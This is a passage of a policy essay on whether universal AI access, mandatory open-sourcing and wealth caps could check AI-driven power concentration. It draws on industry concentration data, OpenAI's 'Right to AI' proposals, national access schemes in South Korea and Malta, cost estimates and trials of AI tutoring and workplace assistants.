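# Universal AI access, mandatory open-sourcing and wealth caps as checks on concentrated power

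## What power concentration is, and where each proposal would act on it

Power is concentrated when a few people, companies or governments can decide matters that affect everyone else, and everyone else has little means of stopping them. Political thinkers worried for centuries about absolute monarchs, and later about one-party states and industrial monopolies. Rulers and owners have always depended on other people to work, fight and administer, and those people could refuse. If advanced artificial intelligence lets machines do the same jobs, refusing achieves less.

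Writers on AI policy have proposed several measures that supporters hope will spread power more widely. Universal access would entitle everyone to use AI tools, or to receive a share of the computing capacity behind them. A release mandate would legally require developers to make a model, or part of it, available to the public. A wealth cap would set a legal maximum on personal wealth, which amounts to a 100% tax on everything above a threshold. These measures would act on quite different things, and identifying those things requires some vocabulary.

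### Power and its extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber: power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power in this sense is partly relative. A tool that makes everyone twice as effective may leave each person no better able to prevail over a rival who also has it.

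Their definition of extreme power concentration has three conditions, all of which must be met. AI must enable one actor, or a small group, to acquire power. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. And the arrangement must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows rich on a good AI product meets only the first condition. A dictatorship that uses AI to repress its citizens, but falls ten years later, has disempowered people without becoming entrenched.

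Stead and Hobbs describe several ways an actor could acquire power. It might have better models than anyone else because it gradually built a lead, because AI research suddenly sped up inside one laboratory, or because it stole or seized the systems. It might have chips and data centres that others lack. Or it might gain more than others from widely available AI by combining it with something they do not have. A government could combine AI with an existing security apparatus. A developer could sell its systems to everyone and still capture almost all the economic benefit.

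Disempowerment can be political (a coup, say, or the corporate capture of a regulator), economic, military, or epistemic (through control over what people know and believe). Entrenchment is the least familiar component, and it accounts for most of what makes the concentration "extreme". Heads of state have needed generals and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and chief executives have needed boards and managers. Loyal AI systems could let a leader do without these people. Ordinary workers, soldiers and customers could lose their leverage in the same way. Values built into AI systems might also outlast a leader's death or a change in society's views. Stead and Hobbs offer this as a framework for sorting scenarios and attach no probabilities to them.

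### Capability, wealth, control and authority

People who argue about AI and power often conflate four things, though a person can have one without the others. AI capability is what a person can get done with the AI systems available to them. Wealth is what a person owns. Control of an organisation is the ability to direct it through votes, a board seat or an executive post. State authority is the legal right to command, backed by courts and police.

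AI capability, wealth and control over companies do not always go together. A doctoral student who runs a downloaded model on a university's servers has AI capability not far short of the best that companies sell, but has no fortune or staff and holds no office. An heir whose billions are in index funds is very rich but directs no company, because the funds' managers cast the votes that go with the shares. Those managers have a say over hundreds of companies that they do not own.

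Officials can also have power through their authority alone. The US Department of War designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on the military use of Anthropic's model, a dispute that Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot. The department's officials didn't need to own shares in Anthropic or have their own model to do this.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and four actors who wield them: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. It includes AI systems because of their function in society and does not attribute personhood to them. The distinction between capability, wealth, control and authority is narrower, because it classifies what a human being can have and treats AI as something that people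 use or direct.

People treat money, chips, AI capability and control of a firm as one thing because each can often be converted into another. Money buys chips, chips make more capable models possible, those models earn money, and whoever controls a firm decides who may use its best model. But conversion takes time and laws can obstruct it, so a remedy that acts directly on one of the four will affect the others only to the extent that the conversion happens.

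### What a model is, and who can hold one

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output on a vast body of data. Anyone with the finished weights and enough compute (chips and data-centre capacity) can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, whether or not the public can use it.

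Copying weights costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the original holder, because weights are files. Compute, however, is physical, so when one person uses an hour of chip time, nobody else can use that hour.

Most people who use a frontier model do not have its weights. They send requests to servers that the developer runs or rents, and the developer can raise the price, change the model or close their accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Users still do not learn how the developer made the model. People often call these models open-source too, but in the strict sense an open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study, change and rebuild it. A release mandate could require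 either kind of release, or something weaker.

By the measure in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. That is slightly more than the group had found in October 2025. Any lead that a developer keeps inside the company would add to this four-month gap.

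### How concentrated the industry is

Concentration varies by layer and is heaviest at the bottom, where factories make the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to industry figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rival, Samsung, had 5.9%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover chips for phones and laptops as well as for AI. Stead and Hobbs put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at around 90%.

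Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, though its share depends on the measure. Stead and Hobbs give it 83% of the market by value in early 2026. Estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* put its share of computing power shipped between April and June at 62.5%, against 25.4% for Google. Its lead may be shrinking. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that JPMorgan analysts calculated Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers had fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. But TSMC also supplies Nvidia's rivals, so competition between designers does little to reduce their dependence on TSMC.

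The next layer is ownership of the finished chips. Analysts compare different chips in "H100-equivalents". One unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute on this measure at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stead and Hobbs attribute more than two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which looks too high beside these figures because Meta alone had roughly a tenth. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

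Cloud companies rent out much of this capacity. Amazon had 26% of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61%, compared with 63% a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Newer providers that specialise in AI have been taking business from established ones. About a third of the market is specific to AI, so cloud revenue is only a rough guide to who controls AI compute.

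Frontier developers often rent their computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from a competitor, xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates who uses AI chips separately from who owns them. Its estimates of use at the end of 2025 are as follows.

| Developer | Compute in use, central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
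|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that these five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at that date. Developers' shares could rise quickly, however. If two developers started with 20% of the total and grew their compute by a third more each year than the world did, they would have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and chip production would soon limit growth at that pace.

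Competition among AI models is real. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts the developers whose models offer the best available performance at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically keeps its place for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But the brief also warns that structural risks are growing, with the five largest US technology firms forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion the year before. Its measure also covers only models on sale, so an unreleased model could be far ahead without affecting the count. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) adds that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, so customers can have many models to choose from but very little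 choice in the infrastructure behind them.

### Why income could move from labour to capital

Economists divide income into what people earn by working and what they receive from owning things, such as shares, land or machines. For most people, work is the main source. AI could change how much income comes from each by doing work that employers now pay people to do.

A made-up accounting firm shows how AI can reduce labour's share of income. The firm takes in $100 million a year, pays $60 million in wages and leaves $40 million for its owners. AI then takes over a third of the work, for which the firm pays a developer $5 million. Wages fall by $20 million to $40 million, and the owners keep the remaining $15 million of the savings, so labour's share of revenue drops from 60% to 40%. If competition forces the firm to pass that $15 million on to its clients through lower fees, labour's share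 of the smaller revenue is still only 47%.

Whole economies may not follow this pattern. Cheaper accounting may bring in more clients, and displaced staff may find new tasks that AI does not do. The studies of industrial robots that Marciniak reviews had mixed results. Jobs and wages fell in the American localities most exposed to robots, but total local employment did not fall comparably in Germany, and employment rose in Japan, where cheaper robots let firms expand. The same review cites economic models in which productivity and inequality rise together when ownership is concentrated and new human tasks appear too slowly. Robots do a narrow range of physical jobs, so their effects on employment are a weak guide to those of AI systems that can take on most office work, including some of the new tasks.

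The shift would affect power as well as living standards. A worker whose labour an employer needs can strike, quit or bargain. Someone who lives on state transfers or an owner's goodwill has lost that bargaining power, even if their income is the same.

### Where each proposal would act

A developer uses compute to train a model and holds the weights. People and firms use the model, usually on the developer's terms. Their payments become profit, which raises the value of the developer's shares and makes its shareholders richer. Some of that money goes back into compute, and some may go into politics.

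Universal access addresses the gap between people who can use capable AI models and people who cannot. The developer keeps the weights and, unless the law adds further conditions, the power to set terms. Marciniak calls such power "private governance", since a company can use its terms of service to decide what research its customers may do or whose account to suspend.

A release mandate acts one step earlier, on who holds the model. Once outsiders have the weights, they can run them without the developer's permission, but they still need compute, which the mandate does not supply.

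A wealth cap acts at the last stage, by limiting how much the owners may keep. It restricts the conversion of AI profits into private fortunes, and of those fortunes into influence, without regulating the model or its users. Its defenders often subscribe to limitarianism, the view in political philosophy that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. They made the case for a cap before it was applied to AI.

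Siddarth's *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* distinguishes four things that can be democratised: AI's use, development, benefits and governance. Universal access falls under use, mandatory open-sourcing mostly under development, and a wealth cap under benefits, although Siddarth suggests shared public resources and new corporate structures for benefits instead. Siddarth thinks that public discussion dwells on use and development, and that little progress is possible without equal investment in benefits and governance. None of the three proposals falls under governance, meaning collective decisions about what developers build and deploy. They therefore don't cover control rights, the legal powers to direct a company, which someone can hold with only a small claim on its profits.

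### An imaginary firm

Suppose a firm is worth $2 trillion. It has one million AI chips and an internal model months ahead of the one it sells to the public. Its founder owns 10% of the shares, worth $200 billion, and has 51% of the votes.

The chips put the firm among the leading AI developers but do not make it a giant. One million H100s would have matched the computing power of Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with that much compute could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. One million of Google's newer TPUv7 chips would equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the central estimate for any developer at the end of 2025.

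Suppose a firm's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, which matches the best on sale. With open-weight models four months behind the best on sale, the firm's staff would be using a model about ten months ahead of anything the public could download.

The founder's votes come from a special class of shares, like those held by founders of some real technology companies. If each of the founder's shares carries *v* votes and every other share carries one, the founder's fraction of the vote is 10*v* / (10*v* + 90), which reaches 51% when *v* is about 9.4. The other investors own $1.8 trillion of the firm but cannot outvote the founder on anything decided by simple majority, which normally includes the choice of directors. Through the board, the founder, who holds no public office, can decide who runs the firm, what the chips do and whether anyone outside ever uses the internal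 model.

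## Universal access to AI: what people would be entitled to

A law that gave everyone access to AI would change what people outside the imaginary firm could demand, but the founder would still control the firm's chips, weights and internal model. Those demands would depend on the kind of access the law guaranteed, and supporters of universal access have at least four different kinds in mind.

### Four kinds of entitlement

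The most familiar entitlement is a free or subsidised subscription, an account with a particular service that someone else pays for. A token allowance works more like a voucher. Developers measure the use of a language model in tokens, which are fragments of text, usually a word or less. Each person would get some tokens every month and could spend them with any government-certified provider.

A tradable share of compute would entitle its holder to chip time, which they could use, sell or give away. A personal model would be one whose weights are stored on hardware the user controls. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* similarly recommends open-weight models to governments because sensitive data can stay under local control.

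| Entitlement | Who provides it | Who pays | Can the holder sell it? | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | One developer, or a few that the state selects | The state, or the developer through a free tier | Normally not | The developer, by closing the account or tightening limits; the state, by ending the funding |
| Token allowance | Any certified provider | A public fund | Only if the law allows it | The legislature; a single provider can refuse a customer, who can then go elsewhere |
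| Share of compute | Whoever runs the chips | Unsettled | Yes | The chips' owner, unless the law makes the share property |
| Personal model | Whoever released the weights | The user, for hardware and electricity | Copies can change hands if the licence permits | Nobody remotely, though a state could ban its use |

A personal model is the hardest to take away, but it stays the same until somebody releases a better one. An AI called "personal" may not be a personal model in this sense. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) sets OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). This is a subscription in the table's terms, because OpenAI would make it affordable and easy to use, but the paper makes no provision for users to hold the weights.

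### Universal basic compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested universal basic compute on a podcast as an alternative to universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. He had earlier backed a trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. TechSpot quotes him as saying that everybody would instead get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" (GPT-7 is a hypothetical future model), which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. "You own like part of the productivity," he added, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

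Altman never went into further detail. In a February 2025 essay, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI's benefits may not be widely distributed* (2025), he mentions a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth and warns that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong. It is still unclear who would pay, or whether a slice means a number of queries, a number of chip-hours or a fixed fraction of the fleet. A fixed fraction would grow with the fleet, while a fixed number of hours would shrink relative to what companies have.

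The imaginary firm's million chips supply 24 million chip-hours a day. Sharing them equally among the 270 million or so adults in the United States would give each a slice of about five minutes and twenty seconds of chip time a day. Sharing them among everyone on Earth would give each person about ten seconds. Either way, the firm would have nothing left for research or paying customers. One chip can serve many users at once, so five minutes is plenty for ordinary questions, but it is far too little to train a model. If a million people donated their five-minute slices to a trade union or charity, it would have the equivalent of about 3,700 chips running round the clock.

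The right to resell makes the scheme more flexible but probably weakens it as a check on power. If an hour of chip time rents for $2 (an assumed price), five minutes a day is worth about $61 a year. The most likely buyers are companies that already buy compute in bulk. If most people sold to them, computing capacity would be distributed much as it is now, and the scheme would amount to a small cash payment.

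### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

In August 2025, OpenAI's head of policy argued for a "Right to AI" in *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane compares AI to electricity and clean water and lists six components of the right: compute, public benefit, choice, literacy, improvement and safety. The central entitlement is a modest one, that useful AI tools should be widely available for free. Lehane rules out "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems" and notes that most of OpenAI's users already have a free account.

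The company would therefore have to do little beyond what it does now. The most demanding part for a developer is choice, since Lehane wants people to be able to switch services and take their data and preferences with them. Much of the rest would fall to governments, which would teach AI literacy, open their data sets and speed up planning for power generation and data centres. A legal right normally comes with someone who must honour it and a remedy when they fail to. Lehane specifies neither, so a person who lost a free account would have nobody to hold to the promise. Altman has also compared AI to a utility, saying that people will "buy it from us on a meter", as Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reports. That comparison covers how AI would be sold, but the law often also obliges electricity companies to connect people.

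OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with a 13-page paper of 20 policy ideas. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises the proposal as treating access as essential infrastructure "by ensuring affordable, widespread availability and training". *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the full section invites governments to subsidise access, mentions schools, libraries and underserved communities, and then turns directly to public support for the energy infrastructure that AI needs. Salvaggio also notes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have set up a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. The lobbying is weak evidence about the company's views on access, because the bill also contained safety rules that OpenAI had other reasons to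 oppose.

A university librarian's objection in Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* seems more damaging. OpenAI's paper treats libraries as places where the public can get AI but gives them no part in governing it. It barely covers the concentration of chips, cloud services and data, and focuses much more on sharing the gains, for instance through a public wealth fund, than on who controls AI.

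OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and OpenAI is now paying others to develop them. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 grants. One funds the European Centre for International Political Economy to draft a practical framework for a Right to AI, and another funds a Brazilian mathematics institute to evaluate the right as it applies to research. Results are due in 2027, so what the right would include is not yet settled.

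OpenAI's ambitions have also grown. *The Participation Economy* (2026), which it wrote for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, urges governments to put agents within everyone's reach. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they use far more tokens than chatbots do. In June 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers by usage generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the median firm, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes the gap to training, tools and the redesign of work as well as to access. Even so, if a legislature had set an allowance based on ordinary use in January, that allowance would have been much further below the heaviest users' level by June.

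*Position* (2025) uses the phrase differently, defining a Right to AI as the entitlement of people and communities to shape, critique and govern the AI systems that affect them. OpenAI could give everyone a free account without granting this right, which people could hold even if they never opened an account.

### The Token Floor and the telephone precedent

Frazier (2026) offers the most concrete plan in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*. Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, imagines a taqueria owner in Laredo. Her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI, while she has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges.

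Under the "Token Floor", Congress would set up an AI Access Fund and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified providers. Every American would receive a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of frontier developers above a certain size, or Congress could redirect part of the Universal Service Fund, which already supports telephone and broadband access.

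Frazier rejects Altman's version because a single private company would control it. Letting people switch providers deals with that problem. Frazier's claim that it also keeps the policy from becoming a corporate subsidy is too strong, because public money would still go to AI companies, which would only have to compete for it. Part of any charge on frontier developers would return to them as token purchases. The burden would fall on developers that attracted few allowance holders, and on paying customers if prices rose.

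Frazier does not say how large the allowance would be or whether people could sell it. A million tokens from a small model cost far less than a million from a frontier model, so a workable law would have to set the allowance in dollars or fix exchange rates between models. Certification would also give the government some leverage over developers. An administration in dispute with a developer, as the US Department of War was with Anthropic, could leave that developer's models off the list.

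The comparison with telephones works well for funding. American carriers pay a percentage of certain revenues into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural clinics. But telephone companies have also been common carriers, required to serve any lawful customer on reasonable terms. Neither Lehane nor Frazier proposes such a duty for AI developers, who could still refuse requests and close accounts. Developers sometimes have good reason to do so, because a capable model can help to plan a cyberattack in ways that a telephone line can't.

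The costs of AI also differ from those of telephone service. Once a line reaches a house, another call costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) describes the tension between wider access and resources that are finite and unevenly distributed. A basic telephone remained adequate for decades, but last year's AI model may no longer be good enough for this year's work.

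Another question is when such a duty should begin. Chen's *Access to Generative AI* (2026) describes how access to a technology commonly starts as a privilege and becomes a right once people cannot participate meaningfully in society without it. The precedents suggest that waiting until then can leave many people without access for a long time. Frazier notes that rural Americans waited decades for electricity and that millions of people still lack adequate broadband.

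### What governments already provide

South Korea has the most ambitious national scheme. In July 2026, its science ministry opened bidding for a free, unlimited chatbot and a public-service agent for all 52 million people (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). Domestic models must make up at least half of the service, and the programme runs through 2030. The ministry then chose three consortia, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, and planned a full launch by the end of 2026 after testing (TechRadar, *'Other governments will be watching this closely'*). The ministry wants the services to become agents that find government programmes, submit applications and make payments on a citizen's behalf.

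About 23 million Koreans have used generative AI, and Digital Trends' *South Korea is funding free AI to help citizens book appointments* reports that roughly one in four pay for AI services. The ministry is concerned that people who rely on free versions of foreign services could face new limits and higher prices. The scheme would add a second source of access. The Korean government and its chosen firms could withdraw it, but a foreign company could not withdraw the part that runs on domestic models.

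The government has not disclosed the total cost. Price may be why it isn't simply buying American subscriptions, since 52 million of them at $20 a month would cost about $12.5 billion a year, and the government's entire AI budget for 2026 is about $7.2 billion. In 2026 it is supplying the consortia with 512 Nvidia B200 chips, or one for every 100,000 people, and it plans to subsidise running costs from 2027. Unless the consortia add a great deal of hardware themselves, they will struggle to offer everyone unlimited use of anything but a small model. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI testing company, told TechRadar that it is unclear whether the government or the company will be responsible if a public agent causes harm, and that many citizens won't know whose model they are using.

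Malta chose a foreign product, OpenAI's paid ChatGPT Plus plan. Since May 2026, people registered with Malta's national digital identity system have been able to get a free year of the plan after completing an AI literacy course. Tech Times' *Malta Launches Nationwide ChatGPT Plus Program in Latest AI Education Initiative* (2026) adds that citizens living abroad also qualify. Malta has a little over half a million inhabitants, so even covering all of them at $20 a month would cost around $130 million for the year. Unless somebody renews the offer, users will then have to pay or return to the free version, so it is closer to a long free trial than to an entitlement. Tech Times also reports that the United Arab Emirates is exploring nationwide adoption, which is less definite than Malta's offer.

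In the United States, free premium access has mostly gone to particular groups, such as students, through an offer from Google, and public employees. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a September 2026 deal that waives the company's normal licence fee of $15 per user a month for governments at every level and halves their usage charges.

### What $65 billion a year would buy

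Giving every American adult a $20-a-month subscription would cost 270 million × $20 × 12, or $64.8 billion a year. The five largest US technology firms were on course to invest about ten times as much in 2026, so the sum is large but affordable for the country. But it is about eight times the roughly $8 billion that the Universal Service Fund pays out in a typical year, so that fund could not pay for a Token Floor of this size even if Congress redirected all of its money from telephone and broadband subsidies.

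For that money, each adult would get something like the standard paid plan of a leading chatbot, with a better model and higher limits than the free version. TechRadar prices the best models at $20 to $30 a month, and at $30 the bill would be $97 billion. A government buying for everyone could expect a discount. At the $15 a month that OpenAI normally charges for a government licence, the total would be $49 billion, although that fee does not cover usage.

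If a million tokens cost $10 (again an assumption, since prices vary widely between models), $20 a month would buy two million tokens, or around 1.5 million words. Few people could read that much in a month, but a team of agents that plans, checks and retries its own work could use it up quickly. So $65 billion would buy nearly everyone as much conversation as they wanted, but only a fairly small amount of agent labour, which is the use of AI that large firms are expanding fastest.

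Some of the spending would not expand access because it would go to people who already pay for AI. If one in four American adults already pays, as in South Korea, about $16 billion would go to them.

The cost also depends heavily on what the state promises. Another fall in prices like the nearly 80% drop the OECD measured would cut the cost of today's $20 service to about $4 a month, or $13 billion a year for all adults. A government could guarantee a fixed standard ever more cheaply, but guaranteeing something close to the best model on sale would mean continuing to pay whatever the best model costs.

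### The fear of unequal enhancement

Philosophers argued for spreading powerful tools well before chatbots existed. Their argument came partly from the ethics of human enhancement, which covers drugs, implants and genetic changes that could raise people's abilities above the normal range. *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (Buchanan, Cole and Keohane, 2009) treats enhancement as one case of a wider problem, which is that a powerful innovation can lead to exclusion and domination when it reaches only some people. The paper also counts literacy as a cognitive enhancement, and governments have long worked to spread literacy.

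Suppose that enhancements to thinking and communication allow people to cooperate in a new, far more productive way. Once most people have them, the economy reorganises around this kind of cooperation, and people without them can barely take part. They become "the newly disabled", even though their abilities have not changed. Buchanan and colleagues argue that if wheelchair users have a right to a ramp at the courthouse, this exclusion is also a matter of justice. With AI, firms might come to expect every employee to direct a team of agents, and might not employ someone who had never had access to such agents.

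People can be dominated without being made poor. Suppose a new communications technology gives the few who have it more influence over national politics than everyone else. Because modern states have great power over people's lives, those few could use their influence to deepen other injustices. Buchanan and colleagues would call this unjust even if nobody suffered serious deprivation, just as it was unjust for American women to lack the vote before 1920, whatever their incomes.

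The distinction matters for the proposals above because exclusion is worst when nearly everyone else has the tool, while the risk of domination is greatest when few people do. A guaranteed minimum is a good answer to exclusion because it only has to bring people up to the level at which they can take part. Domination, however, depends on the gap between those people and the best equipped. If everyone received the imaginary firm's public model, they would all have a capable AI, but the firm's staff would still have one that was six months ahead. Papaioannou, who studies the politics of innovation, argues that equal relations between innovators, regulators and the public matter more than equal shares of the products.

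Buchanan and colleagues doubt that prohibition would prevent these injustices, since the effects of an innovation are hard to predict and research tends to move to countries with looser rules. They propose a treaty to create a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. The institute would rely mainly on compulsory licensing, in which a government lets other firms make a patented product without the patent holder's consent. It would keep a watchlist of innovations that were spreading too slowly, warn the producer privately and then publicly, and finally authorise member states to issue licences. Each authorisation would cover a particular country and last one to ten years, though ideally the threat alone would bring prices down.

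Member states' contributions would fund compensation for patent holders, set above the usual royalty of 2–5% but below what a monopoly would earn. Paying nothing would discourage invention, and paying the full monopoly value would reward the behaviour the institute was meant to deter. An assembly of perhaps 32 members would make the decisions, with equal numbers from industrialised countries, developing countries, charities and similar organisations, and innovating firms. Immediate action would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups, so no single group would have a veto.

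The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a voluntary alternative, a fund that would reward drug companies according to how much disease their products prevented. Buchanan and colleagues reply that companies would not trust states to keep paying for decades. In 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national product in aid, but in 2007 only five small European countries exceeded it. The institute would also need contributions, but mostly as a reserve to back up its threats. Buchanan and colleagues admit that patent holders would take a lot of persuading.

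The plan only partly suits AI. It targets goods that are cheap to supply but expensive because of a monopoly. Weights fit that description, but compute does not, since licensing does not produce more chips. Patents are public documents, whereas a developer keeps its weights secret and would have to hand over the file. Buchanan and colleagues allow for extra payments when a producer holds secret information that licensees need, but that would be the normal case with a frontier model. Timing may be the biggest difficulty, because the institute would have to give two warnings and 45 to 60 days for public comment before putting the matter to an assembly that meets once a year. By then, newer models would probably have overtaken the one licensees would receive.

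## Whether equal access to AI would give people equal power

Suppose a government solved these problems of cost and timing and gave everyone the same AI account tomorrow. The hope that power would then spread more widely rests on four premises:

1. AI tools raise what a person can do.
2. Equal access raises it by roughly the same amount for everyone, or by more for people who start out weaker.
3. Greater personal capability turns into bargaining power or political power.
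4. Nobody can withdraw the access when it matters.

If equal access to AI makes everyone in a country more productive but nobody harder to overrule, the country benefits, much as it would from cheap electricity, but power has not been dispersed.

### What AI adds to a person's abilities

Much of the recent evidence comes from education, where researchers can give AI to randomly chosen classes and then set everyone the same exam. They usually report results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of a quarter of an SD moves an average student to about the 60th percentile.

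Of three tutoring trials that reported results in 2026, the one in Sierra Leone had the best results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini model in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on lessons that their teacher had planned, and the teacher then led a class discussion. Scores in these classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, which is over a year of typical progress in poorer countries. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside firm ran the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

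The results from Tennessee were much weaker. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a free learning site, with an AI tutor that offers hints and withholds answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for the site without AI. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the site's founder, stresses the estimated gain of 0.14 SD from a full year of active participation. That is a reasonable estimate for the whole programme, but it doesn't show that the AI tutor contributed anything beyond the extra practice.

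Access to AI may have harmed students at the University of Maryland. The university randomly chose which of 30 instructors would have an AI study assistant on their course pages. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, students with access finished 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale than students without it in the same courses. Across all 2,379 students, the difference was 2.88 points and not statistically significant. Only about 15% of those with access ever used the assistant. If they accounted for the whole 4.12-point drop, they would have lost about 28 points each, which is hard to believe. The university's provost, a co-author of the study, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and led students to use other chatbots. Some of the difference may also be chance.

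A larger university trial, covering 7,200 students in 55 classes, gives supporters of access a good reply. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help. Classes were randomly assigned to get the tools at once or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (SD; 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). They varied so widely, from Socratic coaches to role-play exercises, that the trial cannot show which of them worked. Ordinary chatbots can help too. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with off-the-shelf AI scored 0.27 SD higher on a test they took without it and kept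 that lead a week later, though the quality of their essays hardly changed.

So the premise holds when somebody has fitted the AI to a purpose, but it is much less reliable when people are simply given an account. A policy of token allowances would pay for the account but not for the instructor. Better models may close some of the gap (the Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024). But the main difficulty in Tennessee was that pupils rarely asked for help, and a better model would not solve that if the tutor still waited for questions.

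### Who gains most

The best-known evidence that AI helps less skilled workers most comes from a now fairly old study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), of a company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant in stages. The first draft found that staff with access resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and novices and low-skilled workers 34% more. A later version, with data on 5,172 workers, puts the average at 15% and finds that the quality of the most skilled workers' output fell slightly. Newer workers probably gained more because the assistant passed on habits that good workers already had.

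*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the same kind of work, from an experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba around the start of 2024. Randomly chosen staff got an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each customer chat. Staff with poor ratings improved the most. Customers rated the top fifth lower than before and came back to them more often with the same problem. The gap between workers therefore narrowed, but partly because the best ones did worse. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the routines of people who were handling several chats at once. Blind trust in it probably wasn't the cause, since top performers relied on it less than others did.

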